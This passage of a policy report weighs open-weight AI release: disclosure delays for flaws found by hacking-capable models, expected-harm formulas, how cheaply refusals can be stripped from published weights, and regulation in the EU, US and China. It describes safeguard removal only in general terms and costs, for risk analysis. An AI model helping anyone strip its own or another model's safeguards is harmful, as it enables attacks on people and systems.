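Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 more of the flaws Anthropic reported in 164 days, or about 45 every two weeks. At that pace, they would fix about 2% of the flaws on Z.ai's list in two weeks and the whole list in about two years. The comparison is rough. Z.ai and its partners may have reported many of their flaws months before the launch, and maintainers fix the worst ones first. But both programs send reports to some of the same projects, such as Linux, so they compete for the same maintainers' time.

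Two weeks also looks short compared with the usual timetables of security work. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, notes that 14 days is the longest embargo allowed for flaws reported to certain security mailing lists. Those lists are mostly used to warn the companies that distribute Linux shortly before a fix appears, so the 14 days come near the end of the process. A common limit for the whole process is 90 days. One maintainer who works under that limit wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that the "current flood of reports" was overwhelming the project, and that handling so many in private was causing more accidental leaks.

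Large software projects can speed up how they fix flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that each new version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws, up from about 500 in each version for several years before. Few other projects have as many skilled contributors as Linux.

Two weeks was long enough for Z.ai's partners to try the model on their own systems, and for Z.ai to adjust its refusals and warn the maintainers of the most exposed software. These steps are worthwhile, but they leave nearly all the known flaws in place.

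### Five months for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, according to BISI, and gave it to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the program grew to about 200 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They found more than 10,000 flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

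Writing for Anthropic on September 29, Fasano and colleagues say the announcement came five months earlier. They describe the limited release as a head start, which they think ended with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's weights were published 143 days after April 7, about ten times as long as Z.ai's delay.

The length of defenders' head start depends on the skill measured. According to SecureWorld's headline, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws. Defenders had little more than two months by that measure. The head start lasted until late August only for building complete exploits.

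Even the longer period was much more productive for finding flaws than for fixing them. The number of flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers and that remained unpatched, as far as it knew, rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,500 in November. Reporting a flaw doesn't create it, so the software was safer in November than in May. But people are the bottleneck at every step. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had managed to check 6,376 of them, of which 94% were real. (These figures leave out flaws that Glasswing's members found in their own products. A company like Microsoft can assign staff to those at once, so its record may be better.)

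Unlike Z.ai, Anthropic also had no plan to publish its weights at the end of the waiting period. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use the most capable hacking models. The head start from Glasswing ended when another company caught up, and Anthropic couldn't have extended it.

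### Rivals during the wait

How long a developer can usefully wait depends on its lead. Going by AISI's estimates for hacking, a company with a leading closed model can expect several months before an open-weight model catches up. A company that publishes weights usually has competitors that do the same, and its lead may last only weeks.

GLM-5.3's lead varied with the task. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws in real software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the older Kimi K3 scored 80.0%, according to Z.ai's own table, so delaying GLM-5.3's release could hardly have kept that ability from attackers. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was far ahead, so the delay did withhold a new level of ability to build exploits.

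Defenders also can't assume that only they know about the flaws they find during a delay. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Red Hat's Clemens Lang advises treating any flaw found by a language model as already publicly known, because someone else who asks a similar model a similar question will probably get the same answer. If Lang is right, attackers using older models could have found some of Z.ai's 2,383 embargoed flaws before August 28.

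An analysis on Lawfare also argues that attackers will get such models anyway. This is a good objection to permanent restrictions, but a weaker one to a delay, which is meant to let defenders improve security first.

### When waiting pays

Waiting postpones the benefits of a model along with the harm. Another week is worthwhile if the harm that defenders prevent in that week exceeds the benefit that everyone else goes without:

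r × U × h > b

Here U is the number of serious flaws not yet fixed, r is the share of them that defenders fix in a week, h is the harm avoided for each flaw fixed before release, and b is the benefit of having the open model a week sooner.

Suppose there are 1,000 open flaws, each fix avoids $1 million of harm, and a week of open access is worth $20 million to users. If defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week, the first week of waiting prevents $50 million of harm and costs $20 million. Later weeks prevent less harm because fewer flaws remain. After 18 weeks, about 400 flaws are left and another week would prevent slightly less than $20 million of harm, so the developer should publish. Waiting 18 weeks yields a net gain of about $243 million, compared with about $58 million for waiting two weeks.

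Now suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model after five weeks. Further delay then protects nobody, because attackers already have what they need. The five weeks still produced a net gain of about $126 million, since each week was worth more than it cost. For society as a whole, then, the possibility of a rival is a poor reason not to delay release, though the developer should be ready to end the delay if a rival publishes.

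This result depends on fixes arriving steadily from the start. If sorting and checking the reports takes six weeks and no fixes appear before then, a two-week delay costs $40 million and prevents no harm. If a rival releases after five weeks, the developer has lost $100 million by waiting. Anthropic's early figures are closer to this slower case. At 5% a week, maintainers would have fixed about a quarter of the reported flaws in six weeks, but they had fixed only 6%, or roughly 1% a week. At that rate, the first week of waiting in the example costs $20 million and prevents only $10 million of harm, so waiting isn't worth the cost unless each flaw would do more than $2 million of damage.

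The dollar amounts are invented, and the real value of h for GLM-5.3 is unknown. But the inequality shows that a developer can make each week of delay more valuable by paying people to check reports and write fixes, which raises r. Announcing a delay without paying for repairs does not change r.

Withholding the weights buys time by making everyone wait. Safeguards that take a long time to remove would also buy time, but they would delay only the people whose requests they blocked.

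A developer that decides for itself how long to wait will probably release too soon. It bears part of the $20 million weekly cost of delay through lost revenue and reputation, and it may permanently lose customers to a rival that publishes first. The $1 million cost of each flaw falls on strangers.

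## Rules for counting removal cost in a release decision

Most of the harm from releasing a model's weights falls on people with no connection to the developer, so the developer needs a decision rule that counts their losses. The rule must also set how much credit a model gets for safeguards that some people will remove. Proposals range from giving no credit to requiring a high removal cost for release.

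### The expected-harm calculation

A developer can sort the people who might misuse a model into types, estimate the harm from each type and add up the results:

expected added harm = sum over all types of (N × t × s × h)

For each type, N is the number of people or groups who want to cause the harm, and t is the chance that each one tries to do it with the model. The model raises an attacker's chance of success by s, and each success does harm h. The expected added harm is N × t × s × h, summed over all types. Publishing the weights makes sense if their benefits beyond those of a hosted service exceed this total.

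The variable s accounts for marginal risk. If someone would have attacked anyway with an older tool, s counts only the increase in their chance of success from using the new model, but if they would never have attacked without the new model, s counts their whole chance of success.

Removal cost mainly affects t. A higher cost makes some would-be attackers give up before they start, but it doesn't change how many people want to rob companies or how much a victim loses. Removal cost has a smaller effect on s, because a clumsy removal can leave the model worse at the task. Filtering the training data mainly affects s, since an attacker can still strip the refusals and try, but is less likely to succeed. If the model never refuses the request, as with GLM-5.3 and Irregular's hacking tasks, removal cost doesn't affect the calculation.

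How far t falls depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their risk estimates hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing each type of attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Several of these affect how much a removal cost deters an attacker. A group with $1 million and a year to spend will hardly notice a cost of $4,400, while a teenager with neither money nor skill may find it prohibitive.

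### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model is good at breaking into company networks but refuses to do so until someone removes its safeguards. It will be useful to attackers for two years, and publishing its weights would bring $80 million in benefits that a hosted service could not provide. The last three columns of the table show each type's chance of trying, followed by the expected harm.

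| Attackers | Number | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Free stripped copy | Each pays $4,400 | Each pays $440,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 20,000 | 5% | $1 million | 5%: $50 million | 0%: $0 | 0%: $0 |
| Skilled individuals | 1,000 | 10% | $2.5 million | 20%: $50 million | 10%: $25 million | 0%: $0 |
| Criminal teams | 100 | 20% | $5 million | 50%: $50 million | 50%: $50 million | 10%: $10 million |
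| Well-funded groups | 10 | 20% | $20 million | 50%: $20 million | 50%: $20 million | 50%: $20 million |
| Total | | | | $170 million | $95 million | $30 million |

Suppose first that removal costs $4,400, and that someone soon pays this and shares the modified model. Every attacker can then use it for free, the expected harm is $170 million, and the developer should keep the weights private. If the developer makes removal a hundred times as expensive but someone still pays and shares the result, the expected harm stays the same, because only that person pays the higher price.

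Without sharing, the hundredfold increase in removal cost reverses the decision. When each attacker has to pay $4,400, the expected harm is $95 million, which still exceeds the benefits. At $440,000, the skilled individuals and most of the criminal teams drop out, the expected harm falls to $30 million, and publishing brings a net gain of $50 million.

In practice the developer doesn't know whether anyone will share a copy. If the chance is q, and the copy would appear at once, the expected harm at the higher cost is

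$30 million + q × $140 million

This is less than the $80 million benefit if q is below about 36%. A delay before someone shares a copy has a similar effect. If attackers do their harm evenly over the two years, publishing makes sense only if a shared copy takes more than 15 months to appear. Copies of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards appeared within days, although that model's safeguards were cheap to remove.

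The size of the benefits also determines whether removal cost matters. Without sharing, raising the removal cost from $4,400 to $440,000 changes the decision only if the benefits are between $30 million and $95 million. If the benefits are larger, the model is worth publishing at either cost, and if they are smaller, it isn't worth publishing at either.

A safeguard can be well worth having and still not justify a release, because a rare catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose the model could also help ten people who want to start a pandemic. Each has a 10% chance of trying, the model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and a pandemic does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from these ten people is $10 billion. If the higher removal cost cut each person's chance of trying to 1%, it would prevent $9 billion of that harm, but the remaining $1 billion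 would still be more than twelve times the benefits.

### Four rules applied to the example

A developer could treat removal cost as zero and judge the model without its safeguards, which avoids having to estimate their effect. Another option is to give safeguards partial credit according to which attackers they stop. A regulator could instead require developers to prove that safeguards are durable for any model above a capability threshold. Finally, governments could leave release unrestricted and target hosting, computing and misuse.

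The table applies these rules to the example. For the durability rule, it assumes that removal must cost at least $250,000.

| Rule | Removal costs $4,400 | Removal costs $440,000 | Possible loss at $440,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the stripped model | Withhold | Withhold | $50 million of net benefit if nobody shares a copy |
| Partial credit | Withhold | Publish if the chance of sharing is below 36% | $90 million if a copy spreads after all |
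| Proven durability | Withhold | Publish | $90 million if a copy spreads |
| Free release | Publish | Publish | $90 million if a copy spreads and other controls fail |

### Judging the stripped model

Treating removal cost as zero spares the developer from guessing who will remove the safeguards, how soon, and whether they will share the result. The developer only has to remove the safeguards from a copy and test it, which costs a few thousand dollars for a model like GLM-5.3. Published weights are permanent, so a cheaper removal method found later can still be used on them, but it can't make an estimate of zero too high.

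Several developers already test this way, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines with its Inkling models. In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues also recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.

The rule doesn't define what result is acceptable. In OpenAI's test, the modified gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, as Zhang reports. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the weights after finding that some other open-weight models did about as well, though someone who looked only at the modified model's ability might have been alarmed.

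The main objection to the rule is that it gives developers no credit for making safeguards durable. In the example, they would withhold the hardened model even if nobody was ever going to share a stripped copy. A developer that expects the same decision either way also has little reason to pay for better safeguards, so the rule could discourage research that might eventually make safeguards durable enough for the rule to be too strict.

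Refusals are worth including in an open-weight model even though people can remove them, because they still affect everyone who uses the official version. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out, but on the grounds that people can remove those of closed models too. That comparison is imperfect, because a closed model's provider can notice an attempt and close the account.

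### Partial credit

Crediting a safeguard according to which attackers it stops amounts to using the full calculation, and no other rule does better if the inputs are right. If there is a 20% chance that someone shares a copy of the hardened model, the expected harm is $58 million and the developer should publish, but at 50% it rises to $100 million and the developer should not.

Under the rule, credit also depends on the kind of harm. A refusal that is easy to remove can deserve most of its credit for preventing impulsive harms, but almost none for preventing a criminal team's attacks. Tse and colleagues reason similarly about filters that a developer publishes alongside the weights, which still help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. They don't give a formula for this, however, and no major developer appears to have published one.

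Critics can fairly object that a developer who wants to publish will estimate a 20% chance of sharing instead of 50%, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong before the release. Zhang suggests a partial remedy from medicine, where researchers write down how they will analyze a trial before they see the results. A developer could likewise record its assumptions about attackers before testing the model. That would stop it from adjusting them afterwards to get the answer it wants, though the original assumptions could still be too optimistic.

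There is little evidence so far that people are unlikely to share a model once its safeguards have been removed. No capable model with a very high removal cost has been public long enough to show whether the cost prevents sharing. Until one has, a cautious developer should assume that a copy without safeguards will spread. For harms that people plan in advance, giving partial credit for the removal cost then leads to nearly the same decisions as judging the model without its safeguards.

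### Proven durability above a threshold

A capability threshold would exempt most open-weight models. The developer of a model above it would have to show that the safeguards can withstand a determined attempt to remove them. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best, and it rewards companies that make removal expensive.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, comes close to this position. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. Developers would open a model only when credible evidence showed that they could control its risks. Currently, one company can publish a model with minimal testing even though another would consider it too dangerous to release, and a common threshold would at least hold both to the same standard. Özcan and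 colleagues note that Meta published its most advanced series of open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

The difficulty with this rule is proving that a safeguard is durable. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Durability has the same problem, because a test can reveal a cheap way to remove a safeguard but can't rule out that someone will find one next year. Attackers can undo the best published defenses for research models with less than $100 of computing. If a regulator adopted this rule today, it would in effect forbid open release above the threshold, and supporters who welcome that result should defend the rule as a ban.

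Developers may also be unable to tell whether a model is above the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. A regulator would have to decide whether to count such a model as above the threshold.

Even safeguards that really are expensive to remove might not be enough to justify release. The hardened model in the example meets the $250,000 requirement, yet publishing it loses $90 million if one rich enthusiast pays for removal and shares the copy. A better requirement would depend on who could afford to remove the safeguards and whether they would have a reason to share the result.

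In the United States, such a rule could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

### Free release with controls elsewhere

Opponents of restricting release argue that if a government stops its own companies from publishing capable models, attackers can download a foreign one, so the country loses the benefits without becoming much safer. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng saying that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. These opponents think governments should instead target the sites that share models, the companies that rent out chips, and the people who commit crimes, because governments still have some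 power over them.

Industry and the US government have both opposed restrictions on release. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, 25 companies and organizations had signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on July 24, 2026. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which does not rule out later restrictions. A year earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

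In the example, controls after release would have to prevent more than $90 million of the $170 million in harm. If hosting sites managed to remove every stripped copy, each attacker would have to pay $4,400, and the harm would fall to $95 million, still $15 million more than the benefits. Checks on customers who rent chips might make up the difference, because criminal teams account for more than half of the remaining harm.

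Policing copies and hardening safeguards work much better together. If hosting sites remove every copy and stripping the safeguards costs $440,000, the expected harm falls to $30 million. In the example, hardening alone has no benefit once a copy spreads, and policing alone leaves the safeguards too cheap to strip.

Hosting sites still miss many copies, however. Casper and colleagues observe that large platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their policies. Checking thousands of models is expensive, especially when the checks involve fine-tuning each one, and new models arrive constantly. Neither hosting sites nor chip-rental companies can stop an attacker who already has a copy and owns the hardware. Criminal law still applies to that attacker, but mostly after the damage is done.

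### The green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines several of these rules. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others modify, including stripped ones. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, limit downloads to approved users, or offer a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
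- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line, such as a specified level of danger in cyberattacks or biology. The developer suspends the release.

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand harm. These factors roughly match the terms of the calculation. The first two affect the number of attackers and their chance of trying. Greater capability raises their chance of success, while a resilient society lowers both that chance and the harm from each success. But Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment instead of a numerical threshold, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

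Removal cost matters most in the yellow zone, because once the weights are public, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training. It often doesn't, so Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones and to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk.

This makes it hard for a yellow model to become green through better refusals. It could become green if further testing showed that the stripped model was less dangerous than feared, or if defenders fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Tse and colleagues hold up the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. It began like a yellow-zone release and ended like a green-zone one, but they don't identify a test result that justified the last step.

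The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, one that equals them needs standardized tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it makes the standard depend on the progress of closed models. A model that requires an outside audit today would need only a simplified evaluation once closed models had pulled far enough ahead, even if society had become no better at withstanding the harm it could do. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether cumulative progress has changed the right threshold for release.

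### Proportional testing and the EU's Code of Practice

A regulator that requires tests has to decide how much effort it can reasonably demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes three problems that researchers need to solve first: how informative a test must be, which tests are equally effective (so that developers can use the least burdensome), and how to reduce the burden of testing without losing information.

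By that standard, testing a model with its refusals intact cannot replace testing a copy with them removed. Testing that copy is more work, but a few thousand dollars of computing is little for a company that spent millions on training. Training the copy on dangerous subjects, as OpenAI did, costs more and takes specialists, so a regulator might require it only for models near a threshold. Tse and colleagues support designing evaluations specifically for open-weight releases instead of reusing those for closed models, and cite *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a June 2026 paper by Patricia Paskov, Stephen Casper and two co-authors.

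The European Union has the most developed legal framework. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale danger from the most capable models. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open-weight models that pose this risk have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Releasing such a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

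The Code accounts for developers' inability to monitor a model after publishing its weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, it directs developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. Adversarial testing could reveal a low removal cost, but none of these measures sets a minimum or requires developers to withhold the weights if the cost is too low.

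European rules may also apply to people who remove a model's safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals leaves the model's generality and capabilities largely unchanged, but it could well increase the systemic risk. A hobbyist who uploads such a model might then have the legal duties of an AI company, though these would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

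### Export controls on weights

Export controls, which governments use to keep dangerous technology from foreigners, fit open weights badly. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule, since rescinded, that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models (those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations). WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule didn't apply to published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign customer, but not if it had published them for everyone.

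The exemption follows export law, which generally doesn't restrict public information, and it makes some practical sense because nobody can recall a published file. But it lets a developer avoid export controls by publishing the weights, the only form of release that allows attackers to remove the safeguards unobserved.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order worked quickly because one company controlled all access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month, and no comparable order could have withdrawn that model once its weights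 were public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the developer is one, because the weights are still on its computers. After publication, a government can only restrict the other things attackers need, such as advanced chips or rented computing. Those controls would mainly raise the cost of running a large model.

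Controls on open models also have drawbacks at home. An analysis on Just Security argues that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access and stifle domestic innovation. They would also do little about misuse inside the country. The analysis recommends deciding model by model instead. A broader criticism in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

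### Proposals in the United States and China

Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments had signaled plans to rein in open-weight models. Their proposals since then have mostly concerned security and competition between the two countries, and removal cost plays little part in them.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Tech Policy Press considers the power to block releases missing from safety reviews, which have little force if a model can fail one and still be released. How strict the law would be for open-weight models would depend largely on whether officials tested them with their refusals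 intact or removed. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a separate bill the same month to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively block Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Neither measure would stop a criminal from running a copy on private machines. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's strategy is to give the weights away and sell the technology around them. If so, listing the developers might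 hurt those sales more than it limits the spread of the weights.

China's main proposal, made on October 16, 2026, would place export controls on 23 AI technologies (商务部, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry invited comments until November 15. Exporters had to begin registering at once and must keep doing so until the revised list takes effect. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, much as published weights were under the American rule of 2025.

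谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that China would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The commerce ministry warned that hostile non-state groups might obtain such tools. But it also wants to encourage open-source AI, so companies that open-source controlled AI technology would get almost automatic licences. It isn't clear how the ministry would treat a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3, which can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them.

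The controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the proposal in the context of China's competition with the United States, and the distinction between using a model and obtaining it suits that purpose. It would also suit a policy based on removal cost, because a company that keeps its weights can keep its safeguards in place. But open-source release, the least controllable way of sharing a model, would receive near-automatic licences.

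The interim registration doesn't fill this gap. The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. Its main items don't include a test of the model with its safeguards removed. The form suits a sale to a known customer better than a file that anyone can download. On October 22, six days after the requirement took effect, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).
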